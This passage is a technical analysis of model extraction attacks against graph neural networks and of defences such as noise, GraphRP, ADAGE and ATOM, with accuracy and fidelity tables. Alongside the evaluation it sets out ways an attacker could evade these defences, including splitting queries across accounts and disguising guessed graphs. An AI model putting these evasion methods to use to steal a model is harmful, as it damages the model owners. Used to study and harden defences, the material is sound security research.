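The 50-fold saving in queries that Podhajski and colleagues report on Physics looks doubtful. They say their attack reached 91% accuracy with 100 queries, while the best earlier method needs about 5,000 to do as well. But when they gave Shen and colleagues' attack the same GCN surrogate, it reached 90.6% with 100 queries. They also got 89.9% by training the whole surrogate on 100 random nodes. Physics seems easy to copy with few labels, and much of the saving probably comes from the choice of surrogate.

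The results are more impressive with only ten labelled nodes. The table below shows fidelity for GCN targets and GCN surrogates in the transductive setting.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from Wu and colleagues, random nodes | 45.7% | 41.1% | 67.5% |
| Self-supervised encoder, random nodes | 56.8% | 57.6% | 72.7% |
| Self-supervised encoder, chosen nodes | 72.5% | 72.4% | 80.1% |
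| StealGNN | 21.1% | 23.1% | 33.4% |

Surrogate design matters a great deal. With a GraphSAGE surrogate instead of a GCN, the best version of the attack reached only 46.5% on Cora. An attacker with ten queries would have little way to tell which design worked better.

The new attack also needs less computing time. On Photo it took about 23 seconds, while the original designs of the contrastive attack took 40 to 46 times as long. That is still only 15 to 17 minutes, which would hardly deter an attacker who wanted to save queries.

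### Which nodes are worth querying?

Ten random nodes can easily miss a whole class. If Cora's seven classes were equally large, ten random papers would cover 7 × (1 − (6/7)¹⁰) ≈ 5.5 of them on average. A classifier trained without examples of a class can't learn to predict it, so the surrogate would misclassify about a fifth of the papers because of the missing classes alone.

To avoid this, Podhajski and colleagues use K-means, a standard method that sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. The attacker makes as many clusters as it has queries and queries the node closest to the centre of each. Compared with choosing nodes at random, this raised fidelity by 2 to 6 points with 100 queries. With ten queries and a GCN surrogate, it raised fidelity by 7 to 16 points. But with a GraphSAGE surrogate on Citeseer, fidelity fell from 50.5% to 47.7%, although the results varied by about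 7 points between runs.

Some well-known selection methods did worse than random choice. The table shows fidelity with the same encoders. The budgets appear to be the same as before, with 100 queries for Physics and CS and ten for Cora.

| Selection method | Physics | CS | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.8% | 74.5% | 56.8% |
| Entropy: nodes with the least certain predictions | 54.1% | 58.1% | 34.6% |
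| Farthest-first: nodes far from those already chosen | 77.2% | 55.0% | 62.3% |
| Herding: nodes whose average matches the whole set | 87.8% | 76.8% | 65.4% |
| K-means | 92.7% | 79.2% | 72.5% |

Entropy is a poor criterion for choosing the first nodes to query because the surrogate has learned too little for its uncertainty to be informative. Farthest-first tends to pick outliers, which provide little information about typical nodes. K-means and herding both favour typical nodes.

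*CEGA* chooses nodes in stages, using the results of earlier queries. The paper tests budgets from 2 to 20 times the number of classes, or 20 to 200 nodes for Amazon's Computers graph, which has ten classes. At equal budgets, it reports higher accuracy and fidelity than other selection methods on six datasets. CEGA's lead grew as the budget rose to 10 or 15 times the number of classes, particularly on Computers and an enlarged version of Cora. This fits the poor early results for entropy, since a method that learns from earlier answers needs some answers first. The comparison varies the budget and the selection method, so it doesn't show how well CEGA would choose nodes if the attacker had to infer the links.

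The attack by Podhajski and colleagues assumes that the attacker has a graph with real links, which the encoder uses to choose queries and make predictions. They removed links in one set of experiments on the Physics dataset to test the effect of mismatched data. Fidelity was 89.6% with 30% of the links removed, 89.1% with 50% removed, 81.7% with 90% removed and 77.3% with all removed. These results are probably best compared with the 92.7% from the main experiment, because the result listed beside them for the unaltered graph repeats figures from a test in which the target deliberately gave some wrong labels.

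By that measure, removing half the links lowered the score by less than 4 points, and removing all of them lowered it by about 15. Physics has around 14 links per node, so most nodes would still have several neighbours with half of them removed. The experiment didn't replace the missing links with inferred ones, so an attacker who first ran IDGL to infer them might lose fewer points.

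## Does keeping the graph secret protect the model?

Keeping the graph secret gives some protection when the service looks up the links itself, but very little when clients send their own. When Wu and colleagues' attackers had to infer the links, their copies agreed with the original model somewhat less often but lost little accuracy. Secrecy therefore hinders an attacker who wants to study the original through a copy more than one who only wants a working model. Type II and StealGNN attackers don't need the owner's graph. An owner who wants more protection can restrict what clients send, distort the model's answers or watch for suspicious queries.

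### Which attacks does each design rule out?

The table assumes that a service which looks up the links accepts only the name of an existing node.

| Attack | Service looks up the links | Client sends the links |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-1 and Attack-5 | work as published | become similar to Type II, because the attacker must send its guesses |
| Attack-3 | works, because it makes no queries | works, for the same reason |
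| Type II | ruled out | works as published |
| StealGNN | ruled out | works as published |
| He and colleagues' link stealing | works as published | weakened, because answers no longer depend directly on real links |
| 0-hop link stealing | ruled out | works as published |

Looking up the links stops attackers who invent a graph, but not those who guess the links between real nodes. It also makes the graph easier to steal, because every answer depends on real links. Returning only hard labels would reveal less about the links, but it would not stop Attack-1, which needs only hard labels.

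Restricting each account to its own node would do more to protect the model. An attacker would then need about 677 accounts to repeat Attack-1 on Cora. But if the service lets users edit their features or links, the attacker regains some control over the queries, as in DeFazio and Ramesh's attack.

A company whose customers have their own graphs can't use this design. It has to accept links from strangers, so it needs other defences.

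### Can noise protect the answers?

Shen and colleagues added Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the target's embeddings and t-SNE projections, but this had little effect on their attacks. Adding noise to posteriors does not help against a label-only attack if the top class stays the same. For example, changing 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 leaves the hard label unchanged. StealGNN, Attack-1 and the low-budget attack by Podhajski and colleagues use only the hard label.

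Strong noise can harm honest users as well as attackers. *ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) tested two noise levels on the ACM dataset. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the accuracy of a GAT copy fell only from 88.5% to 87.5%. With a standard deviation of 5, it fell to 36%, but an honest user's accuracy fell to 37%, close to random guessing among ACM's three classes. The second level is 100 times the first, so the test doesn't show whether a level in between would hinder copying without harming honest users as much. The paper describes this as a test on embeddings, but the results for the undefended copies match those it reports elsewhere for posteriors.

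A service has to return some wrong labels to mislead an attacker who uses only hard labels. Podhajski and colleagues tested attacks on a service that changed 10% of its predictions. Their own attack still performed best, and they note that this defence makes the service less accurate. For example, a target that was right on 90% of nodes would be right on about 81%. The attacker's surrogate may lose less accuracy, because training on many answers can average out some of the errors.

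An attacker can also repeat its queries if the service decides separately each time whether to change a label. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two of three answers for a node are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The service can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same query.

### Misleading answers for unfamiliar graphs

*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, published in August 2026, proposes a defence called GraphRP that distorts answers mainly when a query graph looks unfamiliar. Model reprogramming usually adapts a trained model to a new task by learning small changes to its inputs, without changing its weights. GraphRP instead learns changes to the hidden values that make the answers misleading. It handles each query in four steps:

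1. Describe the graph's structure in a list of numbers. These cover the number of links per node, density, clustering, diameter and several eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which reflect its overall shape.
2. Measure the squared distance, d, from this list to the nearest of five typical lists learned from the owner's graphs.
3. Convert the distance to a gate value between 0 and 1, α = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − τ))), where τ is a learned threshold.
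4. At each layer, add α · λ · tanh(δ) to every node's hidden values. Here δ is a learned list of numbers and λ limits the size of the change.

If τ is 0.5, a familiar graph with d = 0.2 gets a gate value of 0.05, and an unfamiliar one with d = 0.8 gets 0.95. To learn δ, the owner needs its private graphs and a separate set of unfamiliar ones. Training rewards correct answers on the private graphs, and answers that differ from the original model's on the unfamiliar ones.

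The table shows accuracy before and after adding the defence, when the target returned posteriors.

| Dataset | Target | GraphSAGE copy | GIUNET copy | GIC copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 94.5% → 93.2% | 76.5% → 60.3% | 93.4% → 78.2% | 90.4% → 75.0% |
| NCI1 | 84.5% → 81.6% | 63.5% → 52.1% | 78.7% → 65.6% | 82.0% → 68.2% |
| ENZYMES | 66.3% → 64.7% | 56.1% → 36.4% | 68.5% → 57.5% | 60.9% → 54.5% |

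The copies lost 6 to 20 points. With hard labels, they lost 7 to 19 points, so GraphRP also works where noise that preserves the top class fails. On NCI1, a copy's accuracy stayed near 55% even when the attacker sent five times as many queries. But some copies remained useful. For example, the GIUNET copy on MUTAG still classified 78% of molecules correctly.

Legitimate users lost 1.3 to 3 points of accuracy, although the paper's text puts the loss below 2%. The defence also made answers about 8% slower. The gate wrongly treated fewer than 6% of legitimate queries as attacks and distorted the answers, but these errors may keep affecting the same people, such as a chemist who studies unusual molecules. The chemist might not notice, because the distorted answers are about as confident as genuine ones, whereas a rejected query would be obvious.

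The paper also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains a generator to imitate the structure of the owner's graphs. On MUTAG, this raised the copy's accuracy only from 60.3% to 61.5%. When 10% of the queries came from the owner's private data, it reached 63.6%. However, an appendix gives different results for the adaptive attack, where the copy's accuracy fell to 52% or 57%. The paper doesn't report gate values for the imitation graphs, so it is unclear whether they didn't look familiar or made poor queries for another reason.

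A mathematical guarantee in the paper offers little additional reassurance. It says that the copy's loss on the owner's data exceeds the target's by at least

(average effect of the distortion) − 2M · TV

where M is the largest possible loss and TV measures how much the attacker's graphs differ from the owner's, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Under the paper's assumptions, the first term can't exceed M, so the bound can't be positive once TV reaches 0.5. The gate's reported AUC of more than 0.91 implies a TV of at least 0.58. The guarantee therefore says nothing useful about attacks that the gate separates this well from legitimate queries.

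The paper doesn't test StealGNN and leaves predictions about single nodes to future work, so it offers no direct evidence about inferred links in Type II attacks.

### Would a guessed graph stand out?

Some of the published query graphs would be easy to recognise:

- **Number of links.** Shen and colleagues' nearest-neighbour graph gives every node at least 24 links, far more than a typical paper has in a citation graph. StealGNN's self-loop graph has no links between nodes.
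- **Density.** StealGNN's cosine threshold could produce about 32 links per node when nodes have only 128 features.
- **Link weights.** A service could reject the fractions in StealGNN's learned matrix if real links are only ever present or absent.
- **Similarity of linked nodes.** Nearest-neighbour graphs leave out many links between dissimilar nodes, which real graphs often contain.

An attacker could hide most of these signs. Since the links don't have to be true, they could copy the link pattern of a public graph of the same kind and add a few links between dissimilar nodes. They could also submit each node's neighbourhood separately, which would give the service less to inspect. These changes might make the queries less informative, but the GraphRP experiments don't measure this effect for guessed links.

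Strict checks would also turn away honest customers. A rule against isolated nodes would reject at least about a quarter of the papers in Shen and colleagues' Citeseer query graph, even with the graph's real links included. In a commercial service, the same rule could exclude new users who have no connections yet.

These checks don't work against Attack-1 because its guessed links never leave the attacker's computer. When the service looks up the links itself, it can only monitor which nodes the attacker queries.

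### Worse answers as queries spread across the graph

ADAGE, the defence that Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic propose, considers all of a user's queries together. It assumes that someone copying the whole model needs answers from many parts of the graph, while an honest user usually asks about a few. The service works as follows:

1. Divide the training graph into communities and compute the average embedding of each.
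2. Assign each query to the community with the closest average embedding.
3. Record c, the share of communities that the user's queries have reached so far.
4. With probability ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(10(1 − 2c))), swap the top class's probability with that of a randomly chosen class.

At 20% coverage, ρ is only 0.2%. It rises to 12% at 40% coverage, 50% at 50% coverage and 88% at 60% coverage. If the target returns embeddings, the service adds Gaussian noise that grows with coverage.

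On the ACM dataset, the ADAGE defense reduced the accuracy of a GAT copy trained on posteriors from 88.5% to 36.9%. Users who queried within one community got 87% to 89% accuracy, compared with 90% for the undefended target. On Coauthor Physics, the accuracy of a GAT copy fell from 92.8% to 55.2%.

These attackers all had real links. ADAGE assigns every query to its nearest community, however far away that is, so invented nodes might appear to cover much of the graph or very little. The experiments don't show how well ADAGE would work against StealGNN.

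An attacker with few queries could also avoid most of the penalty. ADAGE used 300 communities for Coauthor Physics, so 100 queries can reach at most a third of them, at which point ρ is 3.4%. Podhajski and colleagues' attack reached 92.7% fidelity on the same dataset with 100 queries and known links, against a model without this defence. But on Amazon Photo, where ADAGE used 150 communities, 100 well-spread queries could raise ρ to 97%.

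Xu and colleagues tested three ways of adapting to the defence, using ACM and a GAT target:

- **Repeating queries.** Asking about each node up to 200 times and averaging the answers barely helped. With 2,000 repeats, accuracy was still about 14% below the undefended result when the target returned embeddings. For 226 nodes, that means about 452,000 queries.
- **Staying in a few communities.** An attacker who knew the communities perfectly reached 55% when the target returned embeddings, compared with 87% without the defence.
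- **Using several accounts.** The service gave each account differently transformed embeddings, which the attacker had to convert to a common form. Accuracy was 54% with two accounts and 71% with 20, but the conversion took 0.9 and 6.2 hours respectively.

The third result doesn't apply to hard labels, because a class name means the same thing in every account. Five accounts that each covered a different fifth of the communities would together cover the whole graph, and ρ would stay at 0.2% or less for each account. Xu and colleagues suggest making it harder to send revealing queries, for example by requiring extra computation. Without such a measure, StealGNN could avoid much of the penalty if it could aim its invented nodes at chosen communities.

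ADAGE could also penalise honest customers with broad needs. A bank that checked all its accounts for fraud might reach most communities and start getting wrong answers. In the published algorithm, coverage never falls, so a customer who made varied queries over several years would gradually get worse answers. In the tests, covering five communities instead of one lowered a user's accuracy from 88.7% to 86.8%, but none of the tests included an honest user who queried the whole graph.

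The GraphRP paper describes ADAGE as blocking suspicious requests, but ADAGE answers them with more errors. The paper also argues that the two defences can't be fairly compared, because ADAGE needs a record of each user's activity and GraphRP checks each graph separately. ADAGE's record might help against Type II attackers whose graphs look normal, while GraphRP's gate might detect an odd graph on the first query.

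### Detecting an attack from a sequence of queries

*ATOM* tries to identify attackers from the order in which they query nodes. It assumes a service that looks up the links and shows users each queried node's direct neighbours, so the graph is only partly secret. ATOM represents each query by the average embedding of the node and its neighbours, adjusted for how well connected the node is. A neural network then uses the sequence of queries, with emphasis on changes between consecutive ones, to classify the user as honest or an attacker.

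The table shows ATOM's F1 score, which combines the share of attackers it catches with the share of its accusations that are correct.

| Share of queries seen | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.1% | 34.6% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 45.3% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 60.5% | 71.9% |
| 100% | 86.9% | 78.9% | 83.2% |

ATOM performs well only after most of the attack has taken place. By then, the attacker may already have a good copy, because early answers usually raise fidelity more than later ones.

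False alarms could also make ATOM impractical. On Cora, it detected 93.7% of attackers with an F1 score of 86.9%, which implies that about 19% of its flags were wrong. If half the users in the test were attackers, ATOM wrongly flagged about 22% of the honest ones. At that rate, a service with 10 attackers among 1,000 customers would catch about nine of them and flag about 217 honest customers. Blocking every flagged account would therefore shut out far more honest customers than attackers, although the flags could still help staff decide which accounts to investigate.

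The real false-alarm rate is unknown because the honest users were simulated. The researchers labelled a query sequence as honest if it was short or produced a copy with fidelity below 20%, and as an attack if it was long and the copy's fidelity exceeded 65%. An honest customer who asked many varied questions could therefore look like an attacker.

The simulated attackers used real links to choose their queries. An Attack-1 attacker would have to choose nodes at random or by their features, which might produce a different query pattern. ATOM leaves the study of attackers with several accounts to future work.

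### Proving theft afterwards

Watermarks and fingerprints help an owner show that a model is a copy, but they don't prevent the theft. With a watermark, the owner trains the target to give chosen answers to secret inputs, then checks whether the suspected copy gives the same answers. Xu and colleagues describe a watermark by Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2021) that uses a random graph with random features and labels, and a fingerprinting method by Waheed, Duddu and Asokan (2023) that compares the two models' embeddings and doesn't need secret inputs. A copy trained on synthetic graphs would inherit a watermark only if the attacker's queries revealed enough of the watermarked behaviour. StealGNN's random-looking graphs might reveal it more often than real ones, or they might miss the secret inputs entirely. The papers on ADAGE, ATOM and GraphRP discuss ownership checks but don't test whether they still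 work after this kind of extraction.
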